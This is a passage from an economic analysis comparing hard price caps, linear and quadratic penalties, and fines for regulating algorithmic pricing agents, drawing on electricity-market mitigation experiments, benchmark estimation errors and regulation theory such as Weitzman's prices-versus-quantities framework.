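The rule does discourage a seller from being the first to raise its price. A seller that moves alone from 5 to 5 + d loses 2d² in profit, which is very little for a small step. Because its increase lifts the average by d/2, it also incurs a penalty of kd/2. With k = 2 and a step of 0.1, the lost profit is 0.02 and the penalty is 0.10. The rule therefore makes small increases much less attractive to an agent that experiments with them. If agents reach high prices by taking turns to lead, the penalty could keep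 them from starting. The rule has no effect once they have reached high prices, or if they raise prices together.

Leaving a seller's own price out of the average doubles the penalty for moving first, but two equal prices still incur none.

The rule can also keep competing agents below the competitive price. At a common price p, a seller that raises its price alone gains profit at a rate of 15 − 3p and is penalized at a rate of k/2. With k = 2, neither seller has a reason to move from any common price between 4.67 and 5. When costs or demand rise, each seller may wait for the other to raise its price first. Meanwhile, coordinating agents can stay at 6.5.

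The penalty also does not make undercutting more attractive. At a common price of 6.5, a seller that undercuts to 5.375 earns the same as it would without the rule. The rival left at 6.5 loses profit as before and, with k = 2, also incurs a penalty of 1.13. The penalty gives the rival another reason to follow the cut quickly, and an agent that anticipates that response may be less inclined to undercut.

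### Experiments with human sellers

Electricity markets compute offer-based reference levels mainly from periods when competition is supposed to work, and use them to limit offers when it may not. Sellers can therefore raise their offers while no limit applies, which loosens the limit that applies later. Economists call this reference creep.

Whether a seller profits from raising its offers to lift its reference level depends on what the higher offers cost it in the meantime. A plant with many rivals loses sales if it asks for more than they do, but a plant with market power in the periods used to set its reference level loses little and may even gain. Shawhan, Messer and colleagues (2011) tested both conditions in the laboratory in *An experimental test of automatic mitigation of wholesale electricity prices*. They used conduct and impact tests like New York's and set each unit's reference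 level at the recent average of its accepted offers in periods without transmission congestion.

The procedure kept prices close to marginal cost when sellers had little market power in the uncongested periods, but when they had a lot, they gradually raised the market price well above marginal cost. Giberson's *An Experimental Test of Automated Market Power Mitigation Finds the Procedures Work* presents the first result as the main one and the second as a qualification. The qualification matters more for pricing agents, because the agents that cause concern keep prices high without any special event such as congestion. There may then be no competitive period whose prices can be averaged to set a benchmark.

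Kiesling and Wilson (2007), in *An experimental analysis of the effects of automated mitigation procedures*, found less benefit. They compared markets with and without automated mitigation under different degrees of market power, and let participants invest in new capacity as well as set prices. Participants manipulated the trigger price, above which mitigation begins. Long-run prices were no lower with mitigation than without it, and total investment did not change either. New capacity had the largest effect on long-run prices. It may have restrained prices in both sets of markets, leaving less room for mitigation to lower them, so the result does not show that manipulation alone made the rule ineffective.

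According to Fusar Bassini and colleagues, nobody had tested these findings on data from real markets. Their own study looked at whether companies lower their offers when screening is active, not whether they raise them when it is inactive.

The human sellers could work out that a higher offer now would relax a limit later. A simple learning agent would have to discover this from profits that arrive much later, and it might never do so. The limit can be too high even without that discovery. If two agents have already learned to charge 6 whenever the rule is off, a limit based on their average price of 6 is too high from the start.

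### How far offer-based benchmarks miss

A benchmark built from past offers can be inaccurate even if nobody tries to manipulate it. Adelowo and Bohland measured the error with data from the electricity market shared by Spain and Portugal. They calculated the marginal cost of 89 coal and gas plants from fuel prices, carbon prices, plant efficiency, maintenance and taxes, and treated this as the true cost. They then tried to estimate the plants' marginal costs for one week in December 2017 from the offers alone.

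Their starting point was New York's method, applied to the previous 90 days of offers. It missed the true cost by €11.52 per MWh on average, when the typical cost was about €51. For the worst plant, the error was €67.76. They compared it with three alternatives:

| Method | Average size of error, € per MWh | Average error, € per MWh | Plants covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's method | 11.52 | +6.11 | 82 |
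| Best response | 8.92 | +2.71 | 85 |
| Start-up | 7.27 | +0.39 | 72 |
| Clustering | 2.77 | −1.61 | 89 |

New York's method mostly erred upwards, which lets overpricing through. One cause is that companies sometimes include the cost of starting a plant in their offers. The start-up method removes such offers by using only hours in which the company also offered some of the plant's output at a very low price, a sign that the plant was already running. This reduces the error but leaves too little data for 17 plants.

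The clustering method applies the same filter and then pools the offers of similar plants. An algorithm sorted the 89 plants by size and efficiency into four groups: large coal, small coal, large gas and small gas. Every plant in a group gets the same calculation basis, so a single plant's unusual offers have less effect, and a plant with no recent offers still gets a reference level. The largest error fell to €9.50.

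Pooling also makes reference creep harder. *It's in the Data* (Adelowo and Bohland, 2023), a later summary, argues that a company would need to coordinate with the owners of other plants to move the group's average, and that an offer far above the group's would stand out. This is persuasive for a company acting alone, but less so for agents that have learned to raise prices together, since they can raise a group average just as they can raise a market average. The Iberian market was also concentrated, with seven companies producing 97 percent of the gas-fired power in the sample.

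The best-response method assumes that each company chose its offer to maximise its own profit given its rivals' offers, and computes the cost that would make that offer optimal. In the two-seller example, a competing seller charges 5, sells 6 units, and loses 2 units of sales for each increase of 1 in its price. Its margin should therefore be 6/2 = 3, which correctly implies a cost of 2. Coordinating sellers charge 6.5 and sell 4.5 units each. The same calculation gives a margin of 2.25 and a cost of 4.25, more than double the true figure. Because the method assumes there is no coordination, the higher price shows up as a higher cost estimate. If the regulator put 4.25 into the formula for the competitive price, the benchmark would be 6.5, the same as the collusive price.

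Adelowo and Bohland also simulated mitigation with the clustered reference levels and tolerances of €20 or 50 percent. The rule intervened in 4 of the week's 168 hours and raised buyers' surplus in those hours by about a quarter. But the simulation used offers from a market without automated mitigation, where companies had no reference level to inflate. Once a rule was in force, the errors could be worse and the benefits smaller.

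### Demand estimated from the same prices

A regulator that distrusts past prices as a benchmark may use them to estimate demand instead, and then calculate the competitive price. The agents' prices can distort this estimate too if, as in the earlier example of a misspecified demand model, it leaves out the rival's price. The size of the error depends on how closely the two prices move together. In the two-seller example, let ρ be the amount by which the rival's price tends to rise when a seller's own price rises by 1. The regression then finds that an increase of 1 costs 2 − ρ units of sales instead of 2. Sellers that price on this estimate settle at

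p = (15 − 2ρ)/(3 − ρ),

which is 5 when ρ is 0, 5.6 when it is 0.5 and 6.5 when it is 1. If the regulator fits the same curve to the same data, its benchmark is the price the sellers already charge. The measured overcharge is zero in every case.

Baek and colleagues show that many prices could pass such a test. Their proof covers sellers that first try random prices close to a common average and then use the regression for a long time. If the initial average lies between the Nash and monopoly prices, prices stay at that average. If it lies below the Nash price or above the monopoly price, they move to the monopoly price. In the two-seller example, sellers that start around 5.8 would remain at 5.8, and sellers that start around 4.8 would end at 6.5. A regulator using the sellers' regression would approve both 5.8 and 6.5.

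Chance can also determine where prices settle. In one simulated market, the Nash price was 0.67 and the monopoly price was 1. When both sellers began around 0.66, about a quarter of the runs stayed near the Nash price and the rest ended close to the monopoly price. A benchmark estimated from a single run could therefore be about right or 50 percent too high, even with the same sellers, customers and method.

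More random variation in the initial prices brought the outcome closer to the Nash price, because it weakened the correlation between the sellers' prices. Wu and Zeevi (2026) develop this point in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, proving that prices converge to the competitive level if sellers ignore each other's prices but never reduce their experimentation too far. If the experimentation fades too quickly, prices can settle at any level in a continuous range. Three simulations with the same settings ended at different prices, one near the competitive price, one near the collusive price and one in between.

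Wu and Zeevi also find that a seller earns more by including its rivals' prices in its demand model, whatever the others do. If all sellers do this, they learn the true demand and prices become competitive. They conclude that sellers can't reliably collude by ignoring rivals, since each has a reason to stop. This weakens the prediction that markets where sellers ignore each other will be common, but a benchmark estimated from such a market would still be unreliable.

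The regulator can use a similar remedy by including the rival's price in the regression and using data in which the two prices moved independently. Getting such data is the harder part. If both sellers always charge the same price, the curves 11 − p and 11 − 2p + r fit equally well, however much data the regulator collects. The regulator might need to have the sellers vary their prices at random for a while, at some cost in profit. Wu and Zeevi describe a similar cost, an "exploration tax", for sellers that ignore their rivals and have to keep experimenting.

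### What each rule pays for a higher benchmark

How hard agents will try to raise a movable benchmark depends on how much they gain when it rises. For coordinating agents in the two-seller example, the table shows how much each seller's reward per period increases when the benchmark rises by 1.

| Rule | Benchmark rises from 4 to 5 | Benchmark rises from 5 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | 4 | 2 |
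| Linear penalty, slope 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| Quadratic penalty, k = 4 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Hard cap with a band of 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Fine of 3 above a band of 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

In both columns, the hard cap gives agents the largest gain from raising the benchmark. Under all five rules, a small increase in the benchmark gains them 13 − 2p per unit of increase, where p is the price they charge under the rule. With a cap at 5, they therefore gain 3 per unit. The other four rules leave the price at 5.5 when the benchmark is correct, so the gain under each is 2. A rule's shape affects this gain only through the price it produces, and the closer a rule brings coordinating agents to the competitive price, the more they gain from corrupting the estimate the rule uses.

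The shapes differ much more in how strongly they deter agents from pushing the benchmark up. Suppose again that the benchmark is last period's price, starting at 5, and that the agents consider only the current period. A hard cap with no band holds them at 5, because they cannot charge the higher price that would raise the benchmark. A linear penalty with a slope of 2 lets them rise to 5.5, where the penalty for going further would exceed the gain, and a slope of 3 or more keeps them at 5. A convex penalty is the least effective of the three against gradual increases, because each time the benchmark catches up, the next small step again incurs almost no penalty. Under the quadratic penalty with k = 4, the agents charge 5.5, then 5.83, then 6.06, and approach 6.5. A single jump from 5 to 6.5 would incur a penalty of 4.5, whereas 15 steps of 0.1 incur only 0.3 in total.

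Agents that value future profit can also defeat a linear penalty, because they incur it once, when they raise the price, but keep the extra profit in every later period. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used, a permanent gain is worth 20 times the gain in one period, so the slope needed to hold the price at 5 rises from 3 to 60. A slope of 4 would let the price rise to 6.4. A fixed fine of 3 is similarly weak. Agents that raise the price from 5 to 6.5 earn 17.25 after the fine in the first period, instead of 18, but the benchmark then moves to 6.5 and they earn 20.25 in each later period with no fine.

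A Q-learning agent could learn this if its table includes last period's prices, as in the study by Calvano and colleagues, because it could then work out the benchmark from those prices. With a 90-period average, the agent could not tell from the same table how far the benchmark had moved, and it would have trouble connecting a lighter penalty with price increases it made months earlier. A long window makes deliberate manipulation harder for such an agent to learn, but prices would still climb if agents priced at the edge of a band.

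## Choosing a rule by the size and direction of the error

No rule does better than a hard cap when the benchmark is correct, so the case for any other rule depends on the errors the rule-maker expects.

### Every rule at three benchmarks

The table shows prices in the two-seller example, where the competitive price is 5 and the monopoly price is 6.5. The tolerance bands are 0.5 wide.

| Rule | Coordinating, b = 4 | Coordinating, b = 5 | Coordinating, b = 6 | Competing, b = 4 | Competing, b = 5 or 6 |
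|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hard cap | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Linear penalty, slope 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Linear penalty, slope 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 4.33 | 5 |
| Quadratic penalty, k = 4 | 4.83 | 5.5 | 6.17 | 4.43 | 5 |
| Hard cap with a band | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Linear penalty, slope 2, with a band | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Fine of 3 above a band | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5 |

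When the benchmark is too high, softer rules do not help. At a benchmark of 6, coordinating agents charge at least 6 under every rule, and a band lets them reach the monopoly price. Competing agents charge 5 under any rule. A rule-maker who suspects this error has to lower the threshold or improve the estimate.

When the benchmark is too low, competing agents charge 4 under a hard cap or a steep linear penalty, and between 4.33 and 4.5 under the other rules. For coordinating agents, a low benchmark can offset part of the overcharge that a soft rule allows. Under the quadratic penalty they charge 4.83, which is closer to 5 than their price with a correct benchmark, but only because the benchmark error and the penalty's leniency happen to cancel.

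A linear penalty with a slope of 2 brings the price closer to 5 than a hard cap does only if the benchmark is too low by more than 0.5 for coordinating agents, or by more than 0.67 for competing agents. A rule-maker who can estimate the competitive price to within 10 percent therefore gains nothing from this penalty while costs and demand stay the same. The quadratic penalty works better than the cap for competing agents whenever the benchmark is too low, but for coordinating agents only when it is too low by more than 0.3.

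### A jump in cost

Suppose the unit cost jumps from 2 to 5.5 and the benchmark stays at 5. The competitive price rises to 7.33, so the benchmark is 2.33 too low. The table shows what happens to two competing sellers if both stay in the market. The last column gives the highest unit cost at which their reward is not negative.

| Rule | Price | Profit before penalty | Reward after penalty | Highest cost covered |
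|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cap at 5 | 5 | −3 | −3 | 5 |
| Hard cap at 5.5 (band of 0.5) | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Linear penalty, slope 4 | 6 | 2.5 | −1.5 | 5.18 |
| Quadratic penalty, k = 4 | 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 5.60 |
| Linear penalty, slope 2 | 6.67 | 5.06 | 1.72 | 6 |
| Fine of 3 above 5.5 | 7.33 | 6.72 | 3.72 | 7.33 |

Under the cap at 5, each seller loses 0.5 on every unit, so both do better by withdrawing. Brero and colleagues observed the same failure under a fixed threshold. Exceptions for verified costs would prevent this where sellers can document them.

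A steep linear penalty is hardly safer than a cap. With a slope of 4, it lets sellers cover costs only up to 5.18, so at a cost of 5.5 each would rather not sell. If one withdrew and some of its customers moved to the other, as the demand formula implies, the remaining seller could charge about 6.92 and earn a reward of about 1, so the market would keep one seller.

The quadratic penalty, the gentler linear penalty and the fine all keep both sellers in the market, the fine by the widest margin. Under the fine, competing sellers charge the new competitive price, but coordinating sellers would charge the new monopoly price of 8.25 and pay the fine.

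### Limits and charges

*Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives the standard answer in economics to the general question of whether to limit an activity or charge for it. In the paper, a regulator controls how much of something, such as clean air, a firm produces, either by ordering a quantity or by announcing a payment per unit and letting the firm choose the quantity. A regulator that knew all costs and benefits could reach the same outcome either way. Under uncertainty, an order fixes the quantity even when costs turn out unexpectedly high or low, while a payment lets the firm adjust to costs that it knows better than the regulator does.

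Weitzman's formula for the expected advantage of the payment over the order is

Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the error in marginal cost, and C″ is the rate at which marginal cost rises with output. B″ is the rate at which marginal benefit changes with output, which is negative because each additional unit is worth less than the one before. The order is better when marginal benefit falls faster than marginal cost rises. This happens when a small shortfall would do great harm, as with the number of aircraft needed for an emergency rescue. The formula treats both curves as approximately quadratic and assumes that the uncertainties about costs and benefits are independent.

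Weitzman's limit applies to a quantity, whereas a price cap limits what a seller charges. His argument carries over if we treat the price reduction as the regulated activity and the seller's lost profit as its cost. A hard cap then corresponds to the order, and a charge on every unit of price corresponds to the payment. For coordinating agents in the two-seller example, a charge of 3 per unit of price, with no threshold, gives a price of 5 when the sellers' cost equals its expected value of 2.

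| Change in the market | Competitive price | Cap at 5 | Charge of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit cost rises to 3.5 | 6 | 5 | 5.75 |
| Unit cost falls to 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Demand intercept rises to 14 | 6 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Twice as many customers | 5 | 5 | 5.75 |

The charge follows changes in cost much better than the cap. It also comes closer after the rise in demand, although it overshoots. The cap does better when the number of customers doubles, because profits double while the charge stays the same. Weitzman notes that uncertainty about how strongly firms respond to a payment helps make an order the better choice. He also thinks orders are better for avoiding very bad mistakes, since a small error in the payment can change output greatly when marginal cost is nearly flat. In a pricing market with a tenth of the customers, an error of 1 in the charge would move the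 coordinating agents' price by 5 instead of 0.5, unless the price reached a limit first.

The comparison also depends on the harm to buyers. In the two-seller example, a small price increase at 5 costs the buyers of each product 6 per unit of price, because they buy 6 units, but at a price of 6 it costs them only 5. The harm therefore grows more slowly as the price rises, whereas Weitzman's formula favours a limit when the harm grows faster. A limit would be easier to justify for an essential good such as heating or medicine, which buyers would have to go without above some price.

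This translation has two weaknesses. Weitzman's regulator weighs firms' costs against benefits, while the rules here target the competitive price, which does not maximise total surplus. The comparison also assumes that the sellers coordinate. If they compete instead, a charge of 3 pushes their prices one unit below the competitive price, whatever their costs.

Roberts and Spence (1976), in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*, combine the two instruments for pollution by setting a limit and charging firms that exceed it. The charge works as a safety valve, because a firm that finds the limit unusually expensive to meet can pay to exceed it. Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, finds a mixture more attractive than a pure tax or permit system for climate policy.

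A linear penalty above a benchmark has the same structure. In the two-seller example, however, it lets coordinating agents exceed the benchmark too early. With a benchmark of 5 and a slope of 4, they start to do so when their unit cost passes 3. Competing agents do so only when it passes 4, because they gain less from a higher price. No single slope can give competing agents relief from a cost increase without giving coordinating agents relief sooner.

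### Regulating a seller with unknown costs

Research on monopoly regulation is closer to the pricing problem because it concerns the price a seller charges. Amador and Bagwell (2022), in *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, study a regulator that does not know the seller's cost and cannot tax or subsidise the seller. They give conditions under which a price cap is the best rule, and further conditions under which the cap should be high enough for every seller to stay in business. When those further conditions fail, a lower cap can be better, even though it drives out the sellers with the highest costs.

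This strongly supports a cap over other restrictions on which prices a seller may charge. It does not show that a cap is better than a penalty, because a regulator without taxes or subsidies cannot impose a penalty.

Wei and Zou (2025), in *Regulating a Monopolist without Subsidy*, study rules that allow taxes but not subsidies. They find conditions under which the best rule is a "progressive price cap", with no tax up to a benchmark price and a per-unit tax that rises with the price above it. These conditions include a small fixed cost, low costs that are at least as common as high ones, and a restriction on the shape of demand. Under this rule, sellers with low costs charge the benchmark or less, those with higher costs charge more and pay the tax, and those with the highest costs leave the market.

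In one of their examples, a monopolist sells 1 − p units at a price of p, and its unit cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the regulator values profit and consumer surplus equally and cannot use taxes, it does best to leave the price unregulated, because any cap low enough to affect the price would too often drive out a seller with high costs. Solving Wei and Zou's model for the best tax gives a tax equal to the full amount by which the seller's price exceeds a benchmark of about 0.46. A seller that charges 0.60 pays a tax of 0.14, so buyers pay 0.74. The seller leaves the market if its cost is above about 0.73. Total surplus is about 5 percent higher than with no regulation.

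The gain is small partly because the tax raises the price buyers pay when costs are high. A penalty only in an agent's reward does not add to that price. Wei and Zou's result therefore supports a gradual penalty, but their calculation of how steep it should be does not apply to reward penalties.

Uncertainty can also justify a higher cap. *Pro-Consumer Price Ceilings under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Bennett and Chioveanu, 2019) examines a regulator that wants to maximise consumer surplus but does not know demand. Raising the cap slightly does no harm if demand is low, because the market price stays below the cap anyway, and it reduces the shortage if demand is high. With enough uncertainty, the best cap is therefore higher than it would be if demand were known. It should also be higher when sellers compete more strongly, because buyers then need less protection. Similarly, the formula for the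 width of a tolerance band gives a wider band when coordination is less likely.

These shortages arise because each further unit costs more to produce, so sellers supply less at a lower price. In the two-seller example, by contrast, sellers have a constant unit cost and serve everyone at any price above it. When supply shrinks, buyers may lose from a low benchmark even though they pay less. Bulow and Klemperer (2012) show that a price control in a competitive market always reduces consumer surplus if the demand curve is convex and supply responds more strongly to price than demand does. Consumers lose because goods go to people who value them less than others who wanted to buy. Bennett and Chioveanu similarly find that a competitive market should have no cap if goods are allocated badly enough.

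Bennett (2022), in *Rationed price controls and "prices versus quantities"*, applies Weitzman's framework to a private good for which the quantity sold is the smaller of the quantities supplied and demanded. With efficient rationing, the best controlled price is above the expected market-clearing price if the demand curve is steeper than the supply curve, and below it if the supply curve is steeper. A rule-maker who expects shortages therefore needs to know the competitive price and the slopes of both curves before deciding whether to add a margin.

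### Guarding against the worst case

Several of these results require the regulator to assign probabilities to different costs or demands. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, points out that Weitzman's comparison depends on such probabilities, which regulators may lack the evidence to assign. A regulator without probabilities can instead look for the rule that does least badly in the worst case.

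Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *Robust Monopoly Regulation*, take this approach by finding the policy that minimizes the regulator's largest possible regret across all the cost and demand conditions considered. Regret is the difference between what the regulator could have achieved with full information and what it actually achieves. The resulting policy combines a price cap with a subsidy. For each unit sold, the regulator pays the firm the difference between its price and a target price, up to a limit on the total subsidy. The firm can never receive more than the cap per unit. The cap limits how much the firm can take from buyers, and the subsidy encourages it to sell more.

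The two-seller example allows a simpler version of the calculation. Suppose the unit cost could be anything from 0.5 to 3.5, so the competitive price is between 4 and 6, and the sellers may be competing or coordinating. Regret is the distance between the actual price and the competitive price. The best hard cap is 5, with a worst-case regret of 1. This occurs when coordinating sellers with a cost of 0.5 charge 5 instead of 4, or when the cap makes sellers with a cost of 3.5 charge 5 instead of 6. The best linear penalty, which starts at 4.7 and has a slope of 2.1, reduces the worst-case regret to 0.7.

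The penalty loses this advantage if the rule-maker misjudges the size of the market. With twice as many customers as expected, its worst-case regret rises to 1.23, because the penalty is too weak for the profits at stake. With half as many, it rises to 1.30, because the penalty is too strong. The cap's worst case remains 1 in both markets. A penalty therefore protects against uncertainty about cost only if the rule-maker knows roughly how large profits are.

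In *At What Cost?*, Palazzotto and Cristi (2026) calculate how much a fixed cap can achieve when a buyer knows only the range of possible costs. Suppliers bid for a contract, and the lowest bidder wins and is paid its bid. The buyer rejects bids above a cap, and if it rejects them all, it gets the work done elsewhere at the highest possible cost. Palazzotto and Cristi compare the expected cost of doing the work with the cost if the cheapest supplier always did it.

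Without a cap, suppliers can bid so high that their cost differences hardly affect who wins, so a high-cost supplier may get the contract. They can do this without coordinating, because the buyer accepts the lowest bid, however high. If the highest possible cost is R times the lowest, the work can cost up to R times as much as necessary, and the potential waste is unlimited if the possible costs have no upper limit.

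A cap causes a different loss at each end. If it is too high, a more expensive supplier can still undercut the cheapest one and win. If it is too low, the buyer rejects everyone and pays the highest cost. The best fixed cap balances the two. For large R, it is close to e × √(lowest cost × highest cost), where e is about 2.72, and the worst-case ratio is about √R/e + 0.43. The exact formulas give these ratios:

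| Highest cost ÷ lowest cost | No cap | Cap at the highest possible cost | Best fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1.41 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 4.14 |

When the range of costs is fairly narrow, simply capping the price at the highest possible cost removes most of the worst-case waste and never excludes a supplier. Choosing the cap carefully matters much more when the range is wide.

Palazzotto and Cristi also consider caps that the buyer draws at random, keeps secret or reveals only in part. Under a mild condition on how the chance of acceptance falls as the bid rises, none of these can have a worst-case ratio below √R/8, so they can improve on the fixed cap by at most a constant factor. At R = 100, the more precise version of their bound is 1.80, compared with 4.14 for the fixed cap, which leaves room for improvement.

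These bounds concern who does the work, not what the buyer pays, so they do not measure overcharging. They also depend on the buyer having another source at a known cost. Shoppers in an online market may have no such source, and a cap that excludes every seller could leave them unable to buy the product.

### What changes when the seller is a learning agent

In the research on regulation, firms pay taxes and receive subsidies in money. A penalty that exists only in the agent's training signal can make the agent's reward negative while the firm still makes a profit. After the jump in cost to 5.5, a linear penalty with a slope of 4 gives each competing agent a reward of −1.5, while its firm makes a profit of 2.5. If the agent can withdraw its product, it will, and both the firm and its customers will lose. The firm can prevent this by removing that option and using its profit before the penalty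 to decide whether to stay in the market. A steep penalty is then safer for supply than theory suggests, as long as nobody collects the penalty as money.

It also makes subsidies free, because a programmer can imitate one by adding a bonus to the reward. Wei and Zou show that in their example, a regulator able to pay subsidies would bring the price down to marginal cost, whatever that cost was. If coordinating agents in the two-seller example received a bonus equal to their buyers' surplus, they would charge 2, which is their unit cost. But the firm would then have nothing left for fixed expenses, so it would not choose such a reward itself. A regulator that imposed one would still have to ensure that the firm earned enough actual money to stay in business.

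The theory also assumes that sellers find the best response to the rule. In his later work on optimal rewards, Weitzman expects firms to find it by trial and error, so he argues that regulations must stay in place long enough for firms to take them seriously and adjust. That could take a very long time for a slow learner such as a Q-learning agent.

The delay matters most after a cost shock. An agent whose table records only past prices has no entry for the new cost. If competing agents keep charging 5 after the cost rises to 5.5, each loses 3 per period under every rule in the cost-shock table. A soft penalty lets them raise their prices, but they benefit only once they have learned to. A firm could shorten the delay by including cost in the agent's inputs, or by retraining the agent in a simulator whenever costs change.

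Learning also weakens the argument that sellers reveal their costs through their choices. In Wei and Zou's model, only a seller with a high cost gains by exceeding the benchmark and paying the tax. But a learning agent may exceed it because it is still experimenting, or because it stopped learning at a poor price. A regulator that treated such prices as evidence of high costs could raise the benchmark by mistake.

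### Cap or penalty?

The strongest practical argument for a cap is that outsiders can check it. A customer or regulator can compare the posted price with the limit without seeing the agent's software. To verify a penalty in the reward, a regulator would have to inspect the code and establish that the firm used the agent it produced. Weitzman mentions a similar advantage of fixed standards when a pass-or-fail test is much cheaper than continuous measurement. The cap's advantage shrinks if a regulator collects the penalty as a fine, because the regulator can calculate a fine from posted prices as easily as it can check a cap.

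A cap also has no slope to tune to the sellers' profits, but it is less simple to set than this suggests, because its level alone has to allow for all the uncertainty about cost and demand. A cap high enough to allow for a large cost increase also lets coordinating sellers charge up to that level every day, whether or not costs have risen.

A penalty is therefore easiest to justify when costs can jump, the benchmark responds slowly, and the rule-maker knows roughly how much profit is at stake. The penalty's slope has to be gentle, because a steep penalty fails almost as soon as a cap when costs rise, and the rule-maker has to accept the overcharge that a gentle slope allows. A benchmark that follows the market quickly would reduce the need for a penalty, but if it tracks the sellers' own prices, the sellers can push it up by raising those prices.

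A rule-maker can also combine the two, with a gentle penalty that starts at the benchmark and a hard cap above it. Suppose the penalty has a slope of 2 and the cap is at b + 1. At benchmarks of 4, 5 and 6, coordinating agents then charge 5, 5.5 and 6, and competing agents charge 4.33, 5 and 5. After the jump in cost to 5.5 with the benchmark at 5, competing agents charge 6 and keep a reward of 0.5, so they stay in the market. If the market had ten times as many customers, the penalty alone would let coordinating agents charge 6.4 at a benchmark of 5, but the cap would limit them to 6.

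US electricity markets similarly combine mitigation of individual offers with a flat cap on all offers as a backstop. The combination still fails if the unit cost rises above the cap, which is 6 in this example. Raising the cap would protect supply against larger shocks, but it would also let coordinating agents charge more when the penalty is too weak.
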